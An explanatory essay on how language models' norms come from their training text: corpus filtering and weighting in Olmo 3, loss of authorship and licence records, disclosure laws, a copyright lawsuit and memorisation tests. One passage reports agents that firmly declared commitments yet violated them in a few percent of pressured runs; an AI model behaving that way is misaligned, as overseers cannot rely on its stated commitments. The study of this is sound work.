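# How training text shapes a language model's norms, and why the model cannot check that text

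## How a language model is made from text, and what it keeps

A language model is a computer program that takes text and computes how probable each possible next word is. It writes by repeatedly adding a chosen word to the text and running again. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their developers have trained further to answer as assistants. The manners and moral views that such a system shows come mostly from its training text rather than from rules that programmers write. The developer first trains the model on a vast collection of text, gathered largely from the web, and later on much smaller sets that the developer writes, buys or generates. The finished model no longer has this text, which in large part explains why it treats one thing as normal and another as forbidden.

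Developers call the whole body of text the training corpus. Software splits it into tokens, each a word or piece of a word that the model reads and predicts as one unit. The model itself is a set of weights, billions of numbers that determine how probable it considers each possible next token in a given text. Training starts with random weights and changes them in small steps. Each step compares the model's predictions on a batch of text with the tokens that actually followed, then adjusts the weights to make those tokens more probable.

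### The stages of training

Most developers do not publish their training corpora. The Allen Institute for AI does, which makes its Olmo 3 models, with 7 or 32 billion weights, a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the first and largest training stage, pretraining, which uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Web pages supply 76% of them, academic PDFs 14% and program code 7%, while Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks together supply 0.04%. The only task is to predict the next token. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet answer questions. Šekrst (2026) notes in *Who Put the I in AI?* that a base model given a question might continue with another question, because questions often follow questions in its corpus.

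The next stage is midtraining, which uses the same method on selected text. Olmo 3 is trained on 100 billion tokens of this text, heavy in mathematics, code and worked answers, and then on a further 50 or 100 billion to accustom it to long documents. *OctoThinker* (2025) notes that the term "midtraining" has no agreed definition and reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between the first and last stages that is larger than the last and more specialised than the first.

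Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token prediction on example dialogues in which an assistant answers well. Then they show the model pairs of answers, one better than the other, and adjust the weights towards the better one. Many add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a score determines which way the weights move. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) converts the Olmo 3 figures to bytes, at four bytes a token: 23.7 terabytes for pretraining, 600 gigabytes for midtraining with the long documents, and 180 gigabytes for post-training. Post-training therefore uses less than a hundredth as much text as pretraining, and it adjusts weights that already carry tendencies. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) write in *From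 Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* that alignment "does not begin from a blank slate".

A model also has a training cut-off date, after which no text entered the corpus. Individual sources within the corpus can have earlier cut-offs. Olmo 3's web pages run to the end of December 2024, its mathematical web pages to September 2024, and its copy of Wikipedia only to March 2023.

### What next-token training measures

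In pretraining, midtraining and supervised fine-tuning, one quantity steers the changes to the weights. Engineers call it the loss:

L = −Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

Training lowers the sum of −log p over every token in the corpus, where p is the probability the model gave that token based on the text before it. A token adds almost nothing to the sum if p was close to 1, and a lot if p was tiny.

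Suppose a corpus holds ten sentences that open with "a guest must". Seven go on with "wait" and three with "eat". Write p for the probability of "wait" and leave the rest, 1 − p, to "eat". The ten sentences then contribute

L(p) = −7 log p − 3 log(1 − p)

With natural logarithms, an even split (p = 0.5) gives a loss of 6.93. Raising p to 0.9 gives a worse loss, 7.65, because the three sentences about eating now add much more to it. At p = 1 the loss is infinite. The loss is lowest where its slope is zero: −7/p + 3/(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 0.7 and a loss of 6.11. No prediction can lower it further, because the sentences in the text conflict.

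*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives the standard derivation of the general result that lowering this loss brings the model's probabilities closer to the frequencies in its data. A probability of 0.7 therefore reflects how often a word followed other words. It is "not a degree of belief in a proposition" (*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, 2026). A model can match its corpus perfectly and still give a high probability to a falsehood that people often write. Post-training can move the probabilities away from these frequencies, because rewarding preferred answers concentrates probability on those answers.

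Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. When the wrong answers followed a consistent false rule, the right answer got between 47% and 49% of the probability (comparing answers of equal length), about what pure counting predicts. When the errors were random, the right answer got more, 59% in a model with 86 million weights. When the false rule was consistent and appeared more often than the true one, the model usually favoured the false answer. It did so in 72% of pairs when 60% of the answers were false, and in 90% when 80% were false.

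Rival customs about guests are each internally consistent, so they seem more like the consistent false rule than like random error. If they are, nothing in the training objective favours the better custom over the more common one. This is an inference from arithmetic exercises, and one false rule, constructed differently, did fare somewhat worse against the truth. Krestnikov makes no claim about commercial models, which are far larger.

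### Seven authors, or one author copied seven times

The seven sentences about waiting could have come from seven people in seven towns who each wrote the sentence once, or from one person whose sentence six websites copied. The loss contains seven terms of −log p in both cases, so the minimum, every training step and the resulting model are the same. Nothing in the model therefore shows whether seven people agreed or one person was copied.

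Nobody could work out from the prediction alone how many sentences the corpus contained, who wrote them or what order they came in. A split of seven hundred sentences to three hundred, for example, would also give 0.7. Models do store some passages word for word, but a stored passage is not a record of who wrote it.

The example leaves out the context that real sentences come with. People who agree independently seldom use identical words, and a page often has a byline, a publisher's name or a certain tone. The model conditions on all of this. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports that in a corpus of news articles labelled for factuality, two events from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as independence would predict. A model can therefore lower its loss by picking up signs of an unreliable page. This helps it recognize the kind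 of page it is reading but not count independent witnesses, because a wire story reprinted by forty newspapers appears on forty respectable-looking pages and is still one report.

Copying of this kind is common. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) ran a duplicate detector over 200,000 English news articles and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. In a labelled sample of 150 such pairs, most of the copying came from news agencies, newspapers with a common owner and syndication, while 27 pairs were false matches caused by shared boilerplate. The number of copies varies even more for books. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) reports that a sentence from the middle of *Moby Dick* occurs about a hundred times in one published training corpus and about ten times in another.

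Developers remove many duplicates. Exact copies made up 67% of the web documents that remained after the Olmo 3 team's first filters. But even after copies are removed, the number of documents that express a view doesn't show how many authors hold it. The team later repeats documents that it rates highly, so the final counts partly reflect its own choices. The usual detectors also miss paraphrases. The one that Metales and colleagues tested caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 200 articles that a language model had reworded.

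Finished models show a similar weakness when the copies are in the prompt, the text a user or developer supplies when asking. In the same experiments, Microsoft's phi4 accepted 21% of lies about invented people when given one report, and 90% when given three identical reprints. A note explaining that all three came from one wire story made no significant difference to phi4, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the lies when given the note. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) describes further training that, together with a suitable prompt, largely removed a small model's preference for repeated claims. In both cases, though, the prompt contained the labelled sources together, whereas in pretraining the model never processes the whole training text at once.

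### Norms, stated and acted on

For language models, a norm is best defined as a regular pattern in what a system treats as permitted, required, normal or good, whether or not the system can state it. Philosophers usually require more. *Technohybridism* (2026) collects the main accounts. For Robert Brandom, norms exist in the practice of treating performances as correct or incorrect and sanctioning the incorrect ones. For Cristina Bicchieri, a social norm exists when people conform on condition that others do and believe that others expect it of them. The definition used here leaves open whether a set of weights can have expectations and considers only how the model sorts conduct. A model has a norm if it advises a guest to wait, finds fault with a guest who does not, and writes stories in which the host takes offence, whereas writing "whilst" more often than "while" is only a habit.

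*Reading the Room* (2026) reports that language models can imitate a community's behaviour without being able to tell which of its regularities the community enforces. A drawback of the thin definition is therefore that a norm may come from an accidental pattern of behaviour as well as from a rule.

It also leaves room for two norms where one would expect a single one, since what a model states and what it acts on can differ. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten leading models a standard questionnaire about values such as security, tradition and benevolence. Then they had the same models choose among courses of action in 3,000 dilemmas drawn from the discussion site Reddit, where each option expressed a different value. The two profiles correlated at only 0.32. People did little better, at 0.41, so the gap is hardly peculiar to machines. (The models did agree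 with one another: their choices correlated at 0.99 or more for every pair.)

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) tested something closer to action than picking an option. Its agents first declared their commitment to comply and then met pressure to break it. All the models declared strong commitment every time, but a small share of runs in the baseline condition, between 2.9% and 6.2%, still ended in a violation. Because every declaration was equally firm, the declarations could not be used to predict which runs would fail, so evidence about the norm a model acts on has to come from its behavior.

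### Why the model cannot inspect its text

A language model is poorly placed to say which text any of its norms came from. The most obvious obstacle is that the training text is absent when the model runs. A running model consists of its weights and whatever is in the prompt. At two bytes per weight, the larger Olmo 3 takes up about 64 gigabytes, compared with 23.7 terabytes of pretraining text. The weights may hold some passages, but they don't contain a copy of the whole corpus that the model could search.

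Nothing in a trained model links its weights to particular documents. Each training step adjusts many weights at once, later steps adjust them again, and only the sum of the adjustments remains. Šekrst writes that the finished system "carries no visible mark of this history of decisions". Researchers who have the corpus can estimate which documents influenced the model, but the model itself has neither the corpus nor those estimates.

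A language model can answer questions about its training fluently, but those answers are themselves learned. They come from the same weights and computation as its statements on any other subject. Šekrst looked for the stock sentences in which assistants deny being conscious and found them almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the example dialogues of post-training. The study covered only one kind of self-description in small models, with 410 million to 1.4 billion weights, but it illustrates how a developer can train a model to give a particular account of itself. Such an account may well be true, but the model is repeating it secondhand.

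A model connected to a search engine over its training corpus can read the text it was trained on. Even then, finding a passage that matches its behaviour would not show that the passage produced it, because many other pages may have encouraged the same behaviour.

The search engine also shows that "fixed" describes only a trained model's weights. A model with a 2024 cut-off can quote this morning's newspaper if a tool puts the page into its prompt, without any change to its weights. Developers can likewise add filters and policy checks around a model, which Sencar and colleagues distinguish from training. They can also train again and release a new version with new weights.

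Some experimental systems keep learning after release. Metales and colleagues simulated one in which a model of 1.5 billion weights updated itself from thirty days of news reports. A second model judged which claims it should learn. When the judge received one report from each chain of copies instead of every copy, the share of single-source lies it accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on which model was the judge. The software around the learning model held the record of who had copied whom, and used it before the text reached the weights.

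## How the training text is chosen and how its origins are lost

A developer can use a text's author, date or licence only before training, because the weights don't record them. Software discards much of that information even earlier, when it turns web pages into training text.

As a hypothetical example, in 2016 a retired teacher in Manila posts an essay in English on how guests should behave at the table. She signs and dates it and adds a standard Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse the text if they credit her. In 2021 a travel site copies the essay under a new heading, without her name.

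### From web page to plain text

Most open training corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies large parts of the web at intervals and gives the copies away. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took 104 of its releases, going back to mid-2013. The same page can appear in many of them. The table shows how many web documents remained after each step.

| Step | Web documents left |
|---|---|
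| Collection from Common Crawl | 252.6 billion |
| Rules on address, length, symbols, repetition and language | 38.7 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Selection for the final pretraining mix | 3.15 billion |

About one document in eighty reached the final mix, although many of the discarded documents were repeat crawls of the same pages. Other developers work on a similar scale. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus that began as 245 billion raw pages from Common Crawl and third-party providers.

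A program first strips out the page's code and keeps the running text. This preserves the teacher's words, and her name if it appears there, but probably not a licence shown only as a badge or link at the foot of the page.

The web address can also disqualify a page. The Olmo 3 team removed about 1% of documents using lists of banned words from two earlier web corpora, FineWeb and RefinedWeb. *FLUX* (2026) describes a pipeline that rejects every page on a blocklisted domain before examining its content. Another of its rules searches the address for banned strings even inside longer words, so a list containing "sex" would exclude any page with "Essex" in its address. These rules are crude, but together they removed only about a third of one percent of the text in a sample.

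Rules about a page's form remove far more documents. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, limits on length removed 40% of all documents, limits on symbols and missing letters 22%, and limits on repetition within a page another 13%. These rules favor people who write at length, because an essay of ordinary length passes, while a two-line forum reply may be removed even if it is sensible.

The team then used a language classifier to estimate the probability that each page was in English, and kept pages that scored at least 0.65. This step removed only 2.4% of the original pool, but the earlier rules had already removed most of it, so the figure does not show how much of the web is in other languages. *AboutMe* (2024), a study of how filters treat websites whose owners describe themselves, found that common language classifiers can overlook English from countries where it is not the main language, especially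 in Asia. This pattern remained after accounting for the length and topic of the page.

### Which copy survives

The teacher's essay and the travel site's version are near-copies, and the pipeline keeps only one of them. The Olmo 3 software chooses arbitrarily among exact duplicates, but among near-duplicates it keeps the document that Common Crawl visited last. If that is the travel site's version, the pipeline removes the teacher's page and keeps the unsigned copy, with the travel site's address and date.

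The software also searches for passages of 500 bytes or more, roughly eighty words, that recur across the corpus, in order to delete headers, footers and other boilerplate. A long notice about authorship or terms of use that appears on every page of a site would also match.

Removing copies keeps one much-reprinted author from dominating the corpus. It also erases the record of how many sites reprinted a text, which Ettinger and colleagues regard as a weak sign of quality. They discard this record so that they can decide later which texts to repeat.

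### How developers define quality

To make that decision, the team trained a small classifier to tell good documents from ordinary ones. The examples of good text came from four collections: OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat, which consist largely of instructions and dialogues written by language models; WildChat, which contains logs of people talking to ChatGPT; and ELI5, which contains questions and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The examples of poor text were a sample of ordinary web pages. "Quality" here therefore means resemblance to a chatbot's answer or a helpful Reddit post. The classifier does not check whether a page is accurate or its advice decent. An essay that patiently explains table manners probably scores higher than a sermon or a family quarrel on the same subject.

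The team sorted the web pages into 24 topics and ranked the pages in each topic by this score. It dropped the bottom 40% of each topic and repeated the best pages up to seven times. For a page at rank x, where 0 is the worst in its topic and 1 the best, the average number of appearances in the mix follows a curve:

f(x) = C(x − 0.4)^p · e^(λ(x − 0.4)) for x ≥ 0.4, and f(x) = 0 below that

The area under the curve determines how much text the topic supplies. The team chose C, p and λ for each topic to reach the target amount without repeating the top tier more than seven times on average.

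The simplest such curve, a straight line with p = 1 and λ = 0, shows how much the ranking can matter. Suppose a topic should supply as many tokens as its pool contains. The area under the line, C × 0.6²/2 = 0.18C, must then equal 1, so C is about 5.6. Pages in the top 5% appear 3.2 times on average, and pages in the 5% just above the cut appear 0.14 times. If two essays of equal length gave opposite advice, and one was in each group, the higher-ranked essay would get about 23 times the weight of the other.

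Ettinger and colleagues repeat the best pages because, in trials with models of one billion weights, this gave better predictions on test questions in general knowledge, mathematics and code than keeping only the top 5%, 10%, 30% or 50% of pages. The trials did not test how the ranking affects the range of opinions in the corpus.

A definition of quality can also spread from one corpus to another. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss model, notes that a single classifier of "educational" text produced both FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu, two of the model's training corpora. The Olmo 3 team followed DCLM for much of its filtering and for two of its four collections of good examples. Models from different developers may therefore learn from similarly filtered text. For Beam, the developers had language models grade thousands of documents in each subject from 0 to 4 using a handwritten prompt,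 so the prompt's wording influences how they select trillions of tokens.

### Mixture weights and rewritten text

The developer still has to decide how much text each topic and source should supply. The Olmo 3 team trained many tiny models, each with 30 million weights and a different mixture, and measured how well each predicted the answers to test questions. For each test, the team fitted an equation that predicted the result from the mixture. It then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average across the tests, while limiting how often any source could be repeated.

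The resulting mix favoured science, technology and software. Program code grew from 137 billion tokens in the pool to 409 billion in the mix, and mathematical web pages from 34 billion to 152 billion, while Wikipedia and Wikibooks shrank from 3.7 billion to 2.5 billion. In a check with larger models, the new weights for web topics improved the average result across 54 tests of general knowledge, mathematics and code, though results on 13 of them got slightly worse. How much text about religion, politics or family life the model is trained on therefore depends partly on how much such text helps with those tests.

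The team labels about 58% of the tokens in the main midtraining mix as synthetic, which means that language models wrote or rewrote them. One set, with 5.9 billion tokens, began as posts and comments on academic Reddit forums. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned each pair of post and comment into multiple-choice questions. This can remove the commenter's name, tone and hesitation, and can turn a remark that others in the thread disputed into the correct answer.

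Rewriting also changes which licence developers worry about. The team wanted to use SwallowMath, a set of mathematical web pages that another group had rewritten with Meta's Llama, but Llama's licence would have required any model trained on the set to carry "Llama" in its name. Because of the rewriting model's licence, rather than the page writers', the team had a different model, Qwen3, rewrite the same source pages with the same prompt.

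Biases in the source text can survive the rewriting. *BhashaKritika* (2025), a project that generates training text in Indian languages, used a standard measure of how closely words for different groups are associated with good or bad qualities. For religion, the effect size fell from 1.43 in the Hindi web sources to 1.14 in the textbook-style text generated from them, which is still large.

### Whose writing the filters remove

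Google researchers built the C4 corpus from Common Crawl, excluding every page that contained a word from a blocklist of mostly obscene and sexual terms. Jesse Dodge and colleagues reported in 2021 that the blocklist removed African American English more often than other English, which was some of the earliest evidence that filters are not neutral.

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. A dialect classifier labelled 447,032 documents in the unfiltered version as African American Language, and 280,604 in the filtered one. The blocklist removed 37% of these documents but about 8% of documents overall. The paper also tested 16 newer filters, which use statistical models to judge language, toxicity or quality. It gave the filters equal numbers of web texts in African American Language and in the mainstream English associated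 with white Americans. Thirteen of the 16 were more likely to remove the texts in African American Language.

This second result is less secure than it looks. The test used texts to which the dialect classifier gave a probability of at least 0.8. When native speakers checked the classifier's choices in C4, they found features of the dialect in fewer than a third of the texts in that range. Many of the texts they rejected were lists of search terms and musicians' names, so some filters may have been removing spam. The filter test drew on a different corpus, for which nobody reports a similar check. The mainstream texts in the test were also about 50% longer on average, which could have helped them pass the filters.

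The choice of sources may matter more than the filters. Most of the 16 filters rated transcripts of everyday African American speech above tweets and song lyrics, but few such transcripts are online. Much of the dialect on the web is imitation. Native speakers thought 51% of the C4 texts in which they recognised the dialect were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from companies that had borrowed the dialect for their marketing, so a model trained on such text learns in part how advertisers think African Americans talk.

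Filters also do what their designers intend. The C4 blocklist removed many texts that the native speakers considered offensive or stereotyped. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested the effect of filtering on small models trained on a corpus in which 3.4% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Deleting those sentences significantly lowered the models' measured bias and slightly harmed their performance. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance as much but did not lower bias as much, so the smaller corpus alone does not explain the improvement. Having a language model rewrite the toxic sentences lowered bias surprisingly little, possibly because that model introduced its own biases. A developer who drops the blocklist to protect a dialect may therefore let in more text that demeans its speakers.

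Filtering cannot make up for text that was never online. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) sorted FineWeb and its multilingual successor by region and cultural topic. Every combination of broad region and topic had some text, but the amounts differed between regions by a factor of more than a hundred. A model trained on these datasets can learn about table manners in every region, but from a hundredth as much text for some regions as for others.

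### What happens to licences and records

A corpus can record where each text came from, but many record little about it. According to Oumi, which publishes software for training models, the fields in the Allen Institute for AI's Dolma corpus are an identifier, the text, and optional entries for the source and two dates. Oumi lists no field for the author or licence. The institute's later *Dolma 3 Pool*, the source of the Olmo 3 mix, arranges its web documents by topic and quality tier. A single licence covers the whole collection and does not give the terms that an individual author, such as a teacher in Manila, attached to her essay.

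The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers and lawyers, has measured how often datasets lose their licence information. In its first audit, in 2023, the group traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their sources and compared their licences with those shown on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted more than 70% of the licences and had an error rate above 50%. Most of these datasets are used for fine-tuning, so the figures do not describe web pages.

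In 2024 the group examined 14,000 web domains that supply C4 and two other corpora. It found that within a year, site owners had closed off about 5% of C4's tokens to AI crawlers, and 28% of the tokens from its most important, actively maintained sites. They used robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should not visit. Another audit, published at the end of 2024, covered nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, although more than 80% of the source content came with a ban on commercial use. A permissive licence on a dataset is therefore poor evidence of what the original authors allowed.

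Permission can also change after collection. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) checked the addresses in FineWeb-Edu, which records where and when Common Crawl found each text. More than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that had blocked Common Crawl from those pages by August 2025. The check was possible only because the corpus had kept the addresses. Blocking a crawler does not remove a site's pages from a corpus that someone has already downloaded, let alone from a trained model.

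Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025) show in *The KL3M Data Project* that a developer can keep much better records. Their corpus holds 132 million documents from 16 sources and includes a ready-made training set of 579.8 billion tokens, about a tenth the size of the Olmo 3 pretraining mix. They include a source if its text was never under copyright, has entered the public domain, or has a licence with few enough conditions. They store the original file of each document with its source, its licence and a digital fingerprint, and they link every later version back to it. A reader can trace a passage in the training set to its original document, such as the *Northeastern Loggers' Handbook*, which the United States government published in 1951.

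These rules exclude Wikipedia. Its licence requires anyone who reuses the text to credit the contributors and to release any adapted work under the same terms, and Bommarito and colleagues see no reliable way for a language model to credit the particular articles behind an answer. When a licence requires credit, they accept it only if they can reasonably give that credit, for example to a single large publisher such as the European Union, so they would probably leave out the teacher's essay too.

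The remaining text is mostly statutes, court records, patents, company filings and government websites. The corpus includes a law dictionary from 1910 instead of a recent edition, on the grounds that its definitions have stayed stable for centuries. Some have, but a dictionary that old also reflects the assumptions of its time. Knowing where the text came from lets a researcher see whose norms it contains, but does not make those norms representative.

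### What developers must disclose

Most commercial developers publish no records of this kind. Two laws now require them to describe the contents of their corpora.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the European Commission. They must name large public datasets, describe licensed data, user data and synthetic data in general terms, and explain how they dealt with copyright and illegal content. For text they collected from the web themselves, they must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is less. The summary need not name individual works or authors, so the teacher in Manila could not use it to find out whether a model had trained on her essay, unless her site was among the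 listed domains.

In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz described a Mozilla-supported review of the five training data summaries they had found (*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*). Four passed, including those for Apertus and Hugging Face's SmolLM, but Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. They found no summaries from the leading developers and named OpenAI, Google and xAI as having failed to publish one. Some companies had included a paragraph or two about training data in other documents, which does not meet the requirement. They argue that if small teams of researchers can write a full summary, large companies can too.

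That argument is convincing on cost, but large companies also have more to lose, because a detailed summary can help competitors and people who want to sue. The law also gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, but this does not excuse missing summaries for newer models. The review appeared before August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the duty with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is therefore too early to show whether the threat of fines has led the large developers to publish.

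California's Training Data Transparency Act, in force since 1 January 2026, covers generative AI systems available to people in the state and released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. Developers must post a high-level summary of the training datasets on their websites, including their sources or owners, the approximate number of data points and the period of collection. The summary must also state whether the data include copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets, and whether it used synthetic data. Like the European summary, it covers datasets rather than individual works, so nobody could use either document alone to trace a particular norm to the people who wrote about it.

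### What a lawsuit revealed

Courts can compel far more detail than either law requires. In 2024, Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, the developer of Claude, for copying their books. Anthropic's public documents had described Claude's training data in broad categories, such as publicly available information from the internet and non-public data from third parties. According to the court record in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books: nearly 200,000 from a collection called Books3, at least five million from the pirate site Library Genesis and at least two million from another called Pirate Library Mirror. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

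In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on the authors' books was fair use, the American copyright exception that permits some copying without consent. He ruled that scanning the copies Anthropic had bought was also fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated books was not. He did not address whether a model's weights contain copies of the books. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 works.

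The settlement produced a searchable list of those works, so an author can look up whether Anthropic downloaded a particular book from one of the two pirate libraries. The list exists because the authors sued, and it is a better record of origin than either disclosure law requires. But it records only downloads, and Anthropic trained its models on selections from its library, so a listed book may never have been used for training. If it was, the list doesn't show what a model learned from it.

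## Passages stored word for word

A model can store some of its training text almost exactly. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes earlier work in which researchers got Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to reproduce the whole of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly word for word. If a norm came from one famous text, a stored copy of that text would be the most obvious sign of the norm's origin.

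Researchers call it memorisation when a model's weights store a particular training passage, and extraction when someone gets the model to output that stored passage. Seeing a training passage in a model's answer does not prove either, because a user can type in the first line of a novel and ask the model to repeat it. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tried this on OLMo 2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, using 3,000 training passages and 3,000 passages that were not in its training data. The model repeated both kinds equally often.

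Less obvious versions of this mistake have appeared in published research. One test counted a sentence as memorised if software could find a shorter prompt that made the model output it. By this test, Llama 2 13B had memorised a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." Cooper and colleagues then got the same model to output a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended. The test therefore cannot show that the model memorised Gretzky's line, though it may well have.

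### How probable a passage is

A better test starts from the probability that the model gives to the passage. A model predicts one token at a time, so the probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(y₁ … yₙ | prompt) = p(y₁ | prompt) × p(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | prompt, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The training loss for a passage is minus the logarithm of the product of its tokens' predicted probabilities. This product shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer.

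| Average probability per token | Probability of 10 tokens | Probability of 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 0.3 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 7 × 10⁻²⁷ |

(The average here is the geometric mean, the single value that would give the same product if every token had it.)

These numbers mean little without a comparison. An average probability of 0.5 per token would be high for an unfamiliar poem but low for a standard legal disclaimer, which a model can predict from thousands of similar disclaimers in its training text.

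### What makes memorisation more likely

Repetition affects memorisation most directly, because training raises the probability of a passage once for every copy in the corpus. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported in 2022 that models reproduced more of their training text as the number of copies grew, and that larger models reproduced more than smaller ones. Removing duplicates therefore reduces memorisation. The Olmo 3 team repeated its highest-rated pages up to seven times, which probably increases memorisation of those pages.

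Distinctive wording has a more complicated effect. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memorisation by how much a model helps to compress a passage. Software can encode a passage in −log₂ p bits if a model gives it probability p. They compare the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language:

memorised bits = log₂ p(trained model) − log₂ p(reference model)

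If the trained model predicts a passage no better than the reference model does, it has memorised zero bits of it. Suppose the reference model gives a stock phrase a probability of 1/4 and an unusual line of verse a probability of 1/2⁶⁰. A trained model that predicts both with certainty has memorised 2 bits of the phrase and 60 bits of the verse. Storing distinctive wording therefore leaves clearer evidence of memorisation and lowers the loss by more, but it also takes up more room in the weights, so the formula alone does not show that models memorise distinctive passages more often.

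### How much a model can hold

Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can memorise by using text that contains no patterns. They made sequences of 64 tokens and chose each token at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each choice carries 11 bits, because 2¹¹ is 2,048, so a whole sequence carries 704 bits. Knowledge of language doesn't help to predict such a sequence, so a trained model that predicts one better than chance must have memorised at least part of it.

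When small models were trained from scratch on larger and larger collections of these sequences, the total number of memorised bits grew with the collection and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 complete sequences. Storing each weight with twice as many bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra precision did not go into memorising.

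Meta trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, and at four bytes per token, the capacity and the training text compare as follows:

8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 gigabytes

15 trillion × 4 bytes = 60 terabytes

The text is about 17,000 times larger than the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues give a much smaller size for the same text, about 7 terabytes, which is still nearly 2,000 times the capacity. Spread evenly over the training text, the capacity comes to one bit for every 520 tokens.

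The model does not spread its capacity evenly across the corpus, however. If ordinary prose takes about 3 bits per token to encode once a model knows the language (a rough assumption), its 28.8 billion bits could hold 9.6 billion tokens. That is less than a thousandth of the corpus, but it equals 96,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. The weights could therefore contain thousands of complete books and still have most of their capacity free.

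The 3.6-bit figure comes from models with at most 20 million weights, so applying it to a model with 8 billion extrapolates by a factor of 400. It is also a lower bound, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the sequences. An earlier group, using another method, estimated about 2 bits per weight. Even allowing for these differences, the model's capacity would be far smaller than the corpus.

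When Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with real web text, their models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. When the text exceeded that capacity, the models memorised less of each passage and got better at predicting text they had never seen. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room for every passage has to store what many passages have in common. Their models completed training passages no more often than new ones when there was enough training text and every duplicate had been removed.

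They conclude that in this setting, every apparent extraction came from general prediction. Cooper and colleagues object that the supposedly new passages may have included near-copies of training text, and that one method's failure does not show that extraction is generally unreliable. The experiment is also a poor guide to famous texts, because it removed the repetition that makes them easy to memorise. It is more informative about an ordinary page that appears once in the training text.

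### The matched comparison

Cooper and colleagues propose testing for memorisation by comparing training text with similar text that the model cannot have memorised. A researcher collects passages to test, such as paragraphs from Wikipedia entries written before the model's cut-off date. The controls are paragraphs of the same length and format from entries written after that date. The researcher gives the model the opening of each paragraph and scores the paragraph by the probability the model assigns to the actual continuation.

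For every tested passage, the researcher then counts how many of the N controls scored at least as high:

p-value = (1 + number of controls that scored at least as high) / (N + 1)

A small p-value means that hardly any unseen text was as easy for the model to predict as the passage. If a researcher has 999 controls and accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, the p-value must be 0.01 or less, so no more than nine controls may score at least as high as the passage.

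If the model had never seen the passage, its score would be like one more draw from the controls. The score would be equally likely to take any place in a combined ranking of 1,000 scores, so it would reach the top ten only 1% of the time. Statisticians call this a conformal test. It requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed, but it requires enough controls. With 50 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, about 2%, so no passage could be significant at the 1% level.

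The false-positive rate applies to each passage separately. Someone who tests 100,000 unseen passages at the 1% level should expect about 1,000 false positives. If a passage fails the test, that is not evidence that it is missing from the weights, since a different prompt might have revealed it.

The result also depends on how well the controls match. A Wikipedia entry from 2024 may quote older text that the model has memorised, which raises the threshold and makes the test stricter. The error is more serious if the controls are harder to predict for some reason unrelated to training, such as a more technical subject, because the threshold will then be too low and the researcher will find memorisation that is not there.

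### Results for Wikipedia and for books

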